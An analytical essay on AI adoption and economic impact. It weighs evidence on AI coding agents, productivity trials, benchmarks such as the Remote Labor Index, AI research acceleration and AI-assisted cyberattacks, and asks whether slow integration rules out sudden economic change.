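*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline from before agents spread. The researchers trained a program to distinguish human-written from AI-written functions, which are self-contained blocks of code. Most of the human examples dated from 2018, before capable AI models existed. For the AI examples, one language model described a human's function in English and another wrote new code from the description. Once the program was trained, the researchers used it to classify 31 million Python functions from public projects. By December 2024, AI was writing about 30% of the functions from contributors in the United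 States, 24% in Germany and 12% in China.

AI now writes a much higher share of the code at leading AI companies. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that Google's share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% in 2026. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that an engineer at Anthropic and a researcher at OpenAI said publicly that AI wrote all their code, but they were describing only their own work.

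Ordinary firms are well behind the AI industry. According to DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*, developers at more than 500 organisations estimated that AI wrote about 30% of their merged code in early 2026. The payments company Stripe is one exception. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review article, reports that Stripe's agents produce more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week containing no human-written code.

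These shares come from company statements, developers' estimates and a classifier, so small differences between them mean little. They also don't measure how much labour AI saves. If a team still writes 100 lines a day by hand and AI adds 43, AI writes 30% of the code but has replaced none of the team's work.

### How far users have moved to agents

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compared use of ChatGPT with use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the four weeks to 11 June 2026. (All the authors work for OpenAI or did the study as its paid contractors.)

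| Accounts | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Business and other organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

A minority of heavy users accounts for most of the shift. Codex generated 88% of all tokens used by engineers at customer organisations, but only 27% of the average engineer's tokens. Token shares also exaggerate how much work is done with Codex, because an agent that reads files, writes code and fixes errors generates far more text than a chatbot answering a question.

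Personal Codex users have been giving it larger tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of them gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. A language model estimated these times from the requests, and the figures don't show whether Codex completed the tasks.

Users have also begun to turn one-off requests into routines. Codex lets them save instructions for a recurring job as a "skill" that colleagues can reuse. Between March and June 2026, the share of weekly users who used any skill rose from 5.4% to 26.6%. This increase is better evidence of process integration than a rise in messages would be, although many of the skills come from OpenAI and some users may have tried one only once.

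Few Codex users outside OpenAI run several agents at once. In the week that Johnston and colleagues examined, about two-thirds of users at customer organisations never had two agents working at the same time. At OpenAI, 29% of users had five or more working at once.

### METR's trials

Early evidence on output was discouraging. From February to June 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

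That result applies to the tools of early 2025. In a second trial, which METR began in August 2025, tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten programmers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both margins of error include no effect, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

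Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. With AI, three of them take two hours each and the other seven take nine hours each, which saves 31% of the time overall. If the programmer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%. METR is redesigning the trial because of this problem.

Surveys give much higher numbers. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how AI had changed their work. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for jobs that weren't worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small dataset. Even the lower figures may be too high. In the first trial, programmers had overestimated AI's effect on their time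 by 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew that result, reported the smallest gains in the survey.

Line counts also leave the productivity gain uncertain. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that the eightfold increase implies more than twice the output per researcher if the code is as good and as concise as before, but others at METR disagree.

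### From more code to finished software

Field studies from 2026 show clear gains in the work programmers complete. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that run from a text window. The researchers predicted how much these engineers would have done without the tools, based on the output of engineers who never used either. From January to April, adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted (margin of error about 15% to 34%). When the researchers pretended the tools had arrived in October 2025, they found no effect, which makes it less likely that their method produced the gain.

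The gain didn't clearly fade over the four months, unlike in an earlier study of the coding tool Cursor. But merged pull requests can be small or unimportant, and the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

Demirer and colleagues used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to follow the work further, from lines of code to releases. They compared each new user of an AI tool with a developer who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

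| What developers produced | Code suggestions | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

For a developer who adopted every generation of AI tools, including unsupervised agents, the combined increase was about 180% in commits and 30% in releases. People may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would inflate these numbers. To check for this, the researchers examined two products without AI. Commits returned to normal after developers subscribed to one and settled 23% higher after they adopted the other, far below the 109% increase for supervised agents. The increase in releases is less certain, because it was 29% for Claude Code users but close to zero for users of GitHub's and OpenAI's supervised agents.

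Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing and testing. If the output of one stage rises by a factor A and human effort at the next stays the same, output there rises by the factor

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ measures how much a stage depends on the previous stage's output, and ρ depends on how easily that output can replace human effort. The values that best fit the data on code suggestions are θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3, and this value of ρ means that the output replaces human effort poorly.

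With these values, the model predicts that 3.3 times as many lines of code lead to 54% more changed files at the next stage and, four stages later, 9% more releases. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only 9.5%. So once AI has tripled the amount of code, writing it even faster would add very few releases unless AI also helps with later stages. Agents do help with later stages, which probably explains why they raised releases by more than the model predicts for code alone. The model is simplified. It uses the same two values at every stage and leaves out the possibility that programmers move their time from writing to reviewing.

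Code review is under strain in practice. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. For the company as a whole, these problems could cancel much of the gain.

The public has more software to choose from but isn't obviously using more of it. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in the Apple, Google or Chrome stores. The share of new iPhone apps that received fewer than ten ratings in their first three months grew from 79% to 86%.

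The conclusion that the extra apps aren't reaching users in meaningful numbers is a little too strong. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of new apps with at least ten ratings would still have risen by a third. App store data also leave out the software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit may lie. The data end in early 2026, before the current generation of models.

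### Why software moved first

Programmers' work was already digital, so an agent can read the code, the list of known bugs and the history of past changes without anyone scanning a document or visiting a site. Johnston and colleagues add that much of the work divides into separate pieces, so a programmer can give an agent one piece at a time.

Checking code also takes little effort. Programmers wrote automated tests long before they had AI, and an agent can run them hundreds of times before a person looks at the result. People still review the code, partly because tests find only the faults that someone thought to test for.

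Mistakes in software development are also easier to undo than in most other jobs. GitHub and similar systems keep earlier versions of the code, so a team can often reverse a bad change in minutes. Reversing the change does not undo a leak of customer data, so teams that handle such data have reason to review changes more slowly.

Developers often choose their own tools, and new tools spread between colleagues. In a study at Microsoft, engineers had about three times the odds of trying Copilot CLI in a given week if more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager had recently used it. Similar people tend to work together, so imitation may explain only part of this. Employers also limit which tools developers can use. Shortly after the study period, Microsoft announced that it would end most engineers' access to Claude Code and move them to Copilot CLI.

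Programmers could also do much of the integration themselves. A programmer who wants an agent to run the tests every night can write the code to connect it that afternoon, while a claims clerk has to ask the IT department.

### Claims handling and nursing

The same conditions suggest how quickly other occupations could follow. These ratings are rough judgements about typical work in each occupation.

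| Condition | Software development | Claims handling | Nursing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work is already digital | High | High for paperwork, lower where someone must inspect damage | Low, except for records |
| Results are cheap to check | High | Medium, because rules settle the cover but not whether the claimant is honest | Low, because patients respond slowly and for many reasons |
| Errors are reversible | High | Medium, because an insurer can reopen a refused claim but may not recover a wrong payment | Low for medicines and missed symptoms |
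| Workers choose their tools | High | Low | Low |

Claims handling nearly meets these conditions, so parts of it could change quickly. Allianz's system for spoiled-food claims meets the first three, since weather data can confirm that a storm occurred and a mistake costs at most a few hundred dollars. A disputed injury claim meets few of them, even though the same department may handle it.

Claims clerks can't experiment as freely as programmers, which may help explain why fewer of them use AI than would be expected from their tasks. But the same lack of choice lets an insurer with a working system move every clerk to it in the same month.

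In nursing, AI can take over some of the record-keeping but little of the physical care. If a nurse spends three hours of a 12-hour shift on records and AI halves that, the nurse gains an hour and a half, or 12.5% of the shift. That could relieve a short-staffed ward, but someone still has to turn patients, give injections and notice when a patient looks worse than an hour ago. Integrating AI into nursing as deeply as into software development would require capable robots as well as better language models.

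OpenAI's staff show how fast office workers can switch to a new tool when they face few obstacles. According to Johnston and colleagues, its legal and recruiting teams hardly used Codex in January 2026. By early April, Codex generated about 20% of their tokens, and within another month about 75%, while the company was running training sessions. For the average legal user at customer organisations, the share was 1.9%. OpenAI's lawyers can use the tools without limit and work beside the people who build them, so few legal departments could match that pace. The switch to Codex also doesn't show that the legal work itself changed.

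### Firms built around AI

Deep use can also spread through new firms, which can design their work around agents from the start. Kim and Koning (2026), cited in Chatterji and colleagues' study of ChatGPT Enterprise, found that startups built around AI are smaller than comparable firms, have flatter hierarchies and rely more heavily on engineers.

Those differences suggest that the founders organised work differently, but a small staff doesn't prove high output per worker. Anthropic writes that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of one with 1,000. It sells the agents such companies would use and gives no data on firms that have done this.

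Even very productive new firms need time to matter to the whole economy. If they produce 1% of output today and grow by 50% a year while the economy grows by 2%, they will take about six years to reach 10%, or about three and a half years if they double every year. Few firms keep up such growth once they are large, and in regulated fields they also need licences.

Low prices would make new firms' share of sales look even smaller. If they win a tenth of the customers in a market by charging half as much as everyone else, they take only about 5% of its sales. Their effect on the market could still be much larger, because established firms may have to cut prices or reorganise to keep their remaining customers.

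Established firms can also buy the startups or their products, which gives them the technology without the new firm's way of working.

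## Whether slow integration rules out a sudden economic impact

Few occupations offer the conditions that let programmers integrate AI within a few years. Slow integration elsewhere rules out a sudden change to the wider economy only if AI must be integrated into occupations to affect the economy, and if integration stays slow as AI improves. Forecasters disagree about both assumptions.

### The argument that impact will be gradual

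The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor made a detailed case for gradual change in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they don't mean minor, since they compare AI with electricity and the internet. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. AI affects the economy when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it.
2. Productive use requires developers to turn models into dependable products and organisations to change how they work.
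3. Developers learn what to fix from real use, and organisations learn what to change from working products, so both move at the speed of people and institutions.
4. Better models don't remove that speed limit.

They conclude that AI's economic effects will unfold over decades, as electricity's did, and that sudden effects are "implausible" even if the models improve suddenly.

Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of the speed limit. The cars improve with practice, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did when it learned chess in hours by playing against itself. But developing them took more than two decades because companies could expand real-world driving only as fast as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor had also compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. In most of them, organisations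 still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

Caution about adopting AI can be reasonable. For example, the software company Epic sold a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so its test results relied partly on diagnoses doctors had already made.

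Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that once a machine can do a task, the task becomes cheap and people move on to work that machines can't do yet. If a publisher spends 10% of its budget on translation and AI makes translation free, the publisher saves 10%, and a better translation program would save it nothing more. This limits how much one breakthrough can add to output, but translators' income can still fall as quickly as the price of translation.

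The weakest part of the argument is the inference that gradual integration will take decades. AI agents can do much of the integration work themselves, which electric motors couldn't. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the remaining limits lie outside the technology, in laws, trials and people's trust. Those limits are a good reason to expect a delay, but they don't tell us how long it will be. If agents cut the average integration project from two years to one, and firms start their projects sooner because they cost less, a change that would have taken twenty years might take eight. In some industries it might take three or four, which would seem sudden to a government planning its training budget even if the change felt gradual inside each firm.

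### From chatbots to agents

Much of the early evidence for slow diffusion came from chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day.

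GPT-5 weakens that example, because OpenAI built in an automatic switch that decides when a question needs reasoning. The same guide reports that use of reasoning then rose dramatically. The rise didn't require users to learn which model to choose, because OpenAI had made the choice for them. Agents can similarly bypass learning, because someone who hands over a whole task doesn't need to know how to prompt for each step.

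Other barriers are higher for agents. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person can still notice it before acting, but an agent may already have sent the payment. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, reported that agents had become much more accurate over about two years of model releases, while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. His team defined reliability by four properties:

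- Consistency is whether the agent succeeds at the same tasks every time.
- Robustness is whether it still works when its surroundings change slightly.
- Calibration is whether it can tell if it has succeeded.
- Operational safety is whether people can recover from its failures.

Two agents can both have 70% accuracy and differ greatly in usefulness. If one always succeeds at the same seven tasks out of ten, a firm can give it those seven and keep the other three. If the other fails at random 30% of the time, it will complete a five-step process without a mistake only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

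The second agent is far more useful when its work is easy to check. If a test catches every failure and the agent gets three attempts at each step, it succeeds at 97% of steps and completes the whole process 87% of the time. Reliability is therefore a much less serious problem in programming, where such tests already exist, than in nursing.

So the evidence about people's chatbot habits is a poor guide to agents, but the evidence about reliability, liability and reorganisation applies to them at least as strongly. The case for slow change also draws on self-driving cars, which are agents. But a mistaken refund does far less harm than a crash, so most office agents should need less than two decades of practice.

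Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where there was no regulation, and that the adoption rate was important to track. Coding now comes close to a counterexample, since AI agents at Stripe routinely change software that processes payments. Narayanan responds that writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's work, and that people still decide what to build and are responsible for the result.

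### A better model in an existing process

A new model can reach users through the app or software connection they already use. This can cause a sudden economic impact only if customers switch to the new model quickly and it is worth much more to them in their existing uses.

Many paying OpenRouter customers shifted to new Claude models over two months, which Epoch AI attributes largely to how easily a new model plugs into existing software. The pattern for Google's models was less clear. Within about a month of the first Gemini 2.5 models' release, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash went from generating all of the Gemini models' tokens to generating less than half, but it remained the most used Gemini model even after several newer versions had come out. Some customers may have found it good enough or cheaper. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, so a hospital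 that spent months testing one model would probably move more slowly.

The benefit of a new model depends on what the customer has already built. Suppose an insurer's claims system automatically settles the 60% of claims for which the AI's confidence score is high and sends the other 40% to clerks. With a better model, the system sends them only 10%, so their workload falls by three-quarters as soon as the insurer switches. At a second insurer, where clerks use AI to draft letters, the same model produces better letters. The first insurer benefits suddenly because it had already done the slow work of building AI into its claims process.

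The survey figures on hours of AI use give a rough ceiling on how much a better model could raise output per hour in existing uses. In the spring of 2026, 6.3% of American work hours involved AI. If a new model made all that work instantaneous, and people used the freed time just as productively, output per hour would rise by 6.7%, or about three years' normal growth. No model could do that, because people would still have to explain what they want and check the answer. A model that cut the time by a quarter would raise output per hour by at most 1.6%. These estimates leave out better quality, new uses and AI that works inside software without an employee, so the true effect could be larger.

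Even a 1.6% gain within a few months would be remarkable, and the largest possible gain grows as firms integrate AI. If a quarter of work hours involved AI, making that work instantaneous would raise output per hour by a third. Slow integration therefore limits the size of a jump today, but as it continues, later models can have a larger effect on the economy.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that "deployment is not diffusion". They argue that making a new model available to everyone removes only one bottleneck and probably speeds up diffusion only slightly. This is true of firms that still have to create a process, but much less true of firms that already have one. The same connections also spread faults quickly. If a new model makes a subtle error in tax calculations, every firm that switched that week makes it too, which gives careful firms a reason to wait.

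### Aschenbrenner's remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a reason in June 2024 to expect a sudden jump after a slow start. The argument appears in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*:

1. Firms have to do a great deal of tedious work to fit today's limited AI into their processes.
2. AI will become able to do what a remote employee does, such as reading company documents, messaging colleagues and working alone on a project for weeks.
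3. This kind of AI will be much easier to integrate, because firms can give it work in the same way they give it to people.
4. It may arrive before firms have finished integrating the weaker models.

If all four hold, AI's economic value stays modest for some years and then jumps, which Aschenbrenner compares to a sonic boom. He says only that the jump "could be somewhat discontinuous", and he allows that regulation or social choices could slow AI's spread in professions such as medicine and law. He expected AI to be able to do nearly all remote jobs by 2027, with large error bars.

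Aschenbrenner and Narayanan disagree about whether more capable AI will still need as much integration as today's models. Current surveys can't settle this, because both of them would expect the light use of AI that the surveys show. Aschenbrenner's argument even depends on light use, since the jump in economic impact would be smaller if firms had already integrated the weaker models.

Aschenbrenner named three obstacles to a remote AI worker: models couldn't use a computer as people do, couldn't work on anything for long, and lacked the background knowledge that an employee picks up in the first months. He suggested that GPT-4 was like a bright new employee who had arrived five minutes earlier. Agents have since become much better at using computers and completing long tasks. In 2024 Aschenbrenner estimated that a model could do the equivalent of a few minutes of useful human thinking, but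 agents now often finish day-long software tasks. Progress on background knowledge is harder to judge.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of whether AI can replace remote workers, uses 240 real freelance projects, mostly collected from experienced freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. The projects include animation, architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. Each comes with the client's instructions, the necessary files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours.

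Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the AI succeeds if its work meets the instructions at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best result rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

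An improvement like this can suddenly matter to a client. Suppose a client needs 100 projects that cost $200 each from freelancers, or $20,000 in total. The client has AI try every project first, at $20 for each attempt and $30 for someone to check it, and then pays a freelancer for each project the AI fails.

| AI's success rate | AI and checking | Freelancers for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
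| 2.5% | $5,000 | $19,500 | $24,500 |
| 21% | $5,000 | $15,800 | $20,800 |
| 41% | $5,000 | $11,800 | $16,800 |
| 80% | $5,000 | $4,000 | $9,000 |

At these invented prices, using AI loses the client money until it succeeds a quarter of the time. By November 2026 the best model would save the client 16%, while using models with a 21% success rate would still lose money. A client could therefore go from never using AI to trying it on every project within a year, which supports Aschenbrenner. But the threshold depends on how expensive the work is and how easily someone can check it. Logo design and architecture would reach it at different times, so the economy as a whole would change more smoothly than any single market.

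Some features of the index make AI look worse than it would in practice. Every freelancer in the collection had completed the project, so humans score 100% by design, although real clients sometimes get poor work. Other features make AI look better. The researchers excluded projects that required talking to people, physical work, or a long wait to evaluate the result. They also made sure the instructions and files contained everything the job required. The index therefore doesn't test whether AI can gather background knowledge, such as what a client wants from a building, which an architect may need three meetings to find out.

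Evaluators also had the freelancer's finished work for comparison, which an ordinary client would not. Without it, a client could take longer than expected to find out which four projects in ten are good enough.

Epoch AI ran a test closer to ordinary employment by giving models tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. One research organisation can't represent all employers, but the result is consistent with the index, since a model can complete many well-defined projects without being able to replace an employee.

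### What a new employee also needs

A firm still has to integrate a new remote employee, but it has experience giving people access to its systems, teaching them how the firm works, and placing them in a chain of responsibility.

A firm can give an AI agent access to its systems quickly, but giving it broad access is risky. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the security principle of "least privilege", which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. A new accountant might be allowed to read invoices in the first week and approve payments after six months. A firm could expand an agent's access in the same way, but an agent that prepares thousands of payments an hour can do far more damage than an accountant with the same permission.

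Background knowledge takes longer to acquire because much of it isn't written down. A new claims clerk learns from colleagues which repair shops inflate their bills and which customers will complain if nobody calls them. An AI agent can read the manual in seconds, but the manual doesn't contain this information.

Once one AI agent has learned how a claims office works, the firm can run a hundred copies of it, whereas a hundred new clerks would each need training. If an agent and a clerk both take three months to train, the first agent saves no time, but the next 99 can start immediately. This is the best reply to the claim that an AI worker would need as much integration as a human one, and it implies that change inside a large firm could be slow for the first team and fast for the others. Another insurer would still have to train its own agent, because it has different customers and repair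 shops.

Accountability is the hardest to copy. A firm can discipline an employee and a regulator can withdraw a nurse's licence, which gives both workers a personal reason to be careful. An agent has no licence to lose, so a person or the firm has to answer for its work. If one manager has to approve everything a hundred agents produce, the manager becomes the bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that approving every action by hand either cancels most of the benefit or leads the approver to approve things without checking them. They prefer audits, automatic stops and systems that alert a person when something looks unusual. Firms can set these up, but that is also integration work.

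Aschenbrenner is probably right that more capable agents need less integration per task, but "drop-in" overstates how easily they can be put to work. A sudden economic impact is most plausible in remote work where the instructions are complete, the results are easy to judge, and mistakes do little harm. Much freelance work fits this description, but most permanent jobs include many tasks that don't.

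### AI research inside a few laboratories

Some sudden effects could occur even if most firms never integrated AI. AI research is one example, because a few laboratories do much of it and their staff already use agents more than almost anyone else. If agents speed up that research, better models will arrive sooner, whether or not insurers and hospitals integrate AI.

In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI's help with the research. The public version leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic withheld because it could help competitors move faster.

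Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) found that AI models still fall short at inventing training methods. Epoch AI asked models to invent one as good as a recent human method they had not been exposed to. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their results don't measure the ability to invent it.

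These findings are compatible because much research consists of writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks, which AI can speed up even if people still supply the best ideas. Aschenbrenner went further, suggesting that millions of automated researchers could compress a decade of progress in AI methods into a year or less. That requires AI to come up with the ideas too, since progress would otherwise be limited by how quickly people could supply them.

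Even a tenfold increase in research speed would not spread to the rest of the economy by itself. Clinical trials, for example, can still require thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. Narayanan says that AI improving itself, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence are separate developments, none of which guarantees another. But faster research brings forward any model that could act as a remote worker, and makes each new model a bigger improvement over the one it replaces. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

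### Cyberattacks

Attackers can cause sudden harm without waiting for anyone else to adopt AI. A five-person criminal group can reorganise its work around AI agents in a week, and it doesn't need its victims' cooperation, a regulator's approval or a reliable product. An attack that fails 95% of the time can still be profitable if repeating it costs almost nothing.

Signs of this appeared in autumn 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*, Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer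 than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate in October was about eight times the rate in the spring.

Many of the Japanese breaches are thought to involve AI, but reports are a rough measure. One flaw in a popular product can expose hundreds of companies, and a report doesn't show how much money anyone lost. The British agency also found that the attacks it had seen were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but no more inventive, and it said good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

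Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI should help defenders, because they can search their own systems and repair flaws before attackers find them. AI finds flaws very well, but repairing them is slower, because someone has to write the correction, test it and persuade every customer to install it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* cites a count of 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list, and another 4,866 that the company had reported to the software's maintainers. Some of those are recent or minor, but the gap shows how slow integration can make a sudden impact worse, because attackers need to find only one firm that hasn't changed its processes.

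### Acting on expectations

Firms and investors can also change the economy by acting on what they expect AI to do. Suppose 15% of a company's 1,000 employees leave each year and the company normally replaces them. If its directors think AI will soon do a tenth of the work, they can stop hiring, and eight months later the company will have 900 employees without having dismissed anyone or installed any AI. If many companies did this in the same year, young people looking for their first job would find fewer openings long before productivity changed.

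Some companies may only claim to be replacing workers with AI. Narayanan's team looked at companies that blamed AI for laying off software engineers and found that every one was under financial pressure, and that AI was a more convenient explanation. The job losses are real, but announcements of AI layoffs are therefore poor evidence of what AI can do.

Investment has an even more direct effect, because building a data centre adds to GDP during construction, whether or not anyone later uses it well. Axios reported in November 2026 that the AI build-out had contributed to an upward revision of American economic growth in the third quarter, to an annual rate of 4.3%. The effect can also reverse quickly. On 5 November the Nasdaq share index fell by 5.5%, which Reuters attributed to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and possible limits on building data centres.

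Slow integration can even cause this kind of shock. Investors value future profits less the longer they have to wait for them. If they discount future profits at 10% a year, news of a three-year delay reduces what those profits are worth today by a quarter. A company that had borrowed heavily to build data centres could then fail even if the technology worked as promised.

Mistaken expectations can affect the economy quickly, even if they can't drive it for long because firms that cut too many staff will have to hire again and investors will eventually see actual profits. A two-year hiring freeze followed by a recovery would still leave a group of graduates with a bad start to their careers.

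### Which sudden impacts become less likely

Slow integration is strong evidence against some kinds of sudden impact and almost irrelevant to others.

| Sudden impact | Who has to change first | Does slow integration make it less likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity jumps across most industries | Most large firms, and many of their suppliers and regulators | Yes, unless agents come to need much less integration |
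| Productivity jumps where firms already use AI in a process | The AI developer | No, but it keeps the jump smaller |
| AI replaces many freelancers in a few fields | Clients, who can switch one project at a time | Only slightly |
| AI research accelerates | A few laboratories | No |
| Cyberattacks multiply | Small groups of attackers | No, and slow defenders make it worse |
| Hiring or investment changes sharply | Directors and investors, who only need to change their minds | No, and disappointment over delays can trigger it |

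A forecaster who says AI "will not have a sudden impact" needs to specify which impact they mean. The evidence of shallow use is most useful as an argument against a general productivity boom within the next year or two. It does little to rule out sudden harm to particular groups, such as freelance illustrators losing work or hospitals with old software facing cyberattacks.

### Time to adapt or a larger jump later

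Narayanan and Kapoor see the delay as an opportunity. Because benefits and harms arise when people use AI, governments, firms and workers get many chances to influence the result. They can watch early adopters, write rules for the problems that appear, and train people for the work that remains. A twenty-year change also lets many workers retire from a shrinking occupation instead of losing their jobs.

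On the opposing view, capability overhang is unused value that builds up when laboratories improve models faster than firms can integrate them. If something then removed the obstacles to integration, firms would gain several years of progress at once. Aschenbrenner's AI remote worker would do this, because it could handle work that firms had failed to set up any earlier model to do.

Narayanan doubts that the overhang of unused capability is as large as it looks. People who have tried to deploy AI with little success may know something about its practical limits that its developers don't, and the concern they raise most often is reliability. If they are right, part of the overhang isn't real, because a model that can do a task seven times out of ten can't yet do the job. This makes a sudden economic impact less likely today, but it could make one more likely later, because a laboratory that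 solved the reliability problem would solve it for every customer at once.

Slow integration could still lead to a sudden economic impact if most firms face the same obstacle. Imagine 1,000 firms that will all integrate AI within twenty years. If one is waiting to tidy its records, another has a sceptical manager and a third has just bought expensive machinery, about 50 firms will be ready each year and the change will be gradual. If most are waiting for insurers to cover mistakes by AI agents, very little will happen until insurers agree, and then hundreds of firms may integrate AI within a year or two. The medical secretaries who hardly use AI may face a shared obstacle of this kind, because many hospitals depend on records software from a few companies.

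Delay also helps less if people gain no experience during it. Narayanan makes a related point in the slides for his World Bank talk *AI as Normal Technology*, warning that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations makes shocks "much more sudden when they do occur". A bank that spends five years using AI for minor tasks learns how it fails and trains its staff to check it, while a bank that bans AI for five years and then adopts it under competitive pressure has learned very little.

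Firms may have a reason to wait. If a company's directors believe that agents will need almost no integration in two years, they would be foolish to spend $1 million rebuilding a process around today's models. When many companies reason like this, the slow period lasts longer and the later change is faster. Governments also get less warning, because surveys won't pick up the training and new workflows that would normally come first. Governments could ask firms what they are waiting for. If most firms gave the same answer, it would show where a sudden change could start, whereas a wide range of answers would point to a gradual one.
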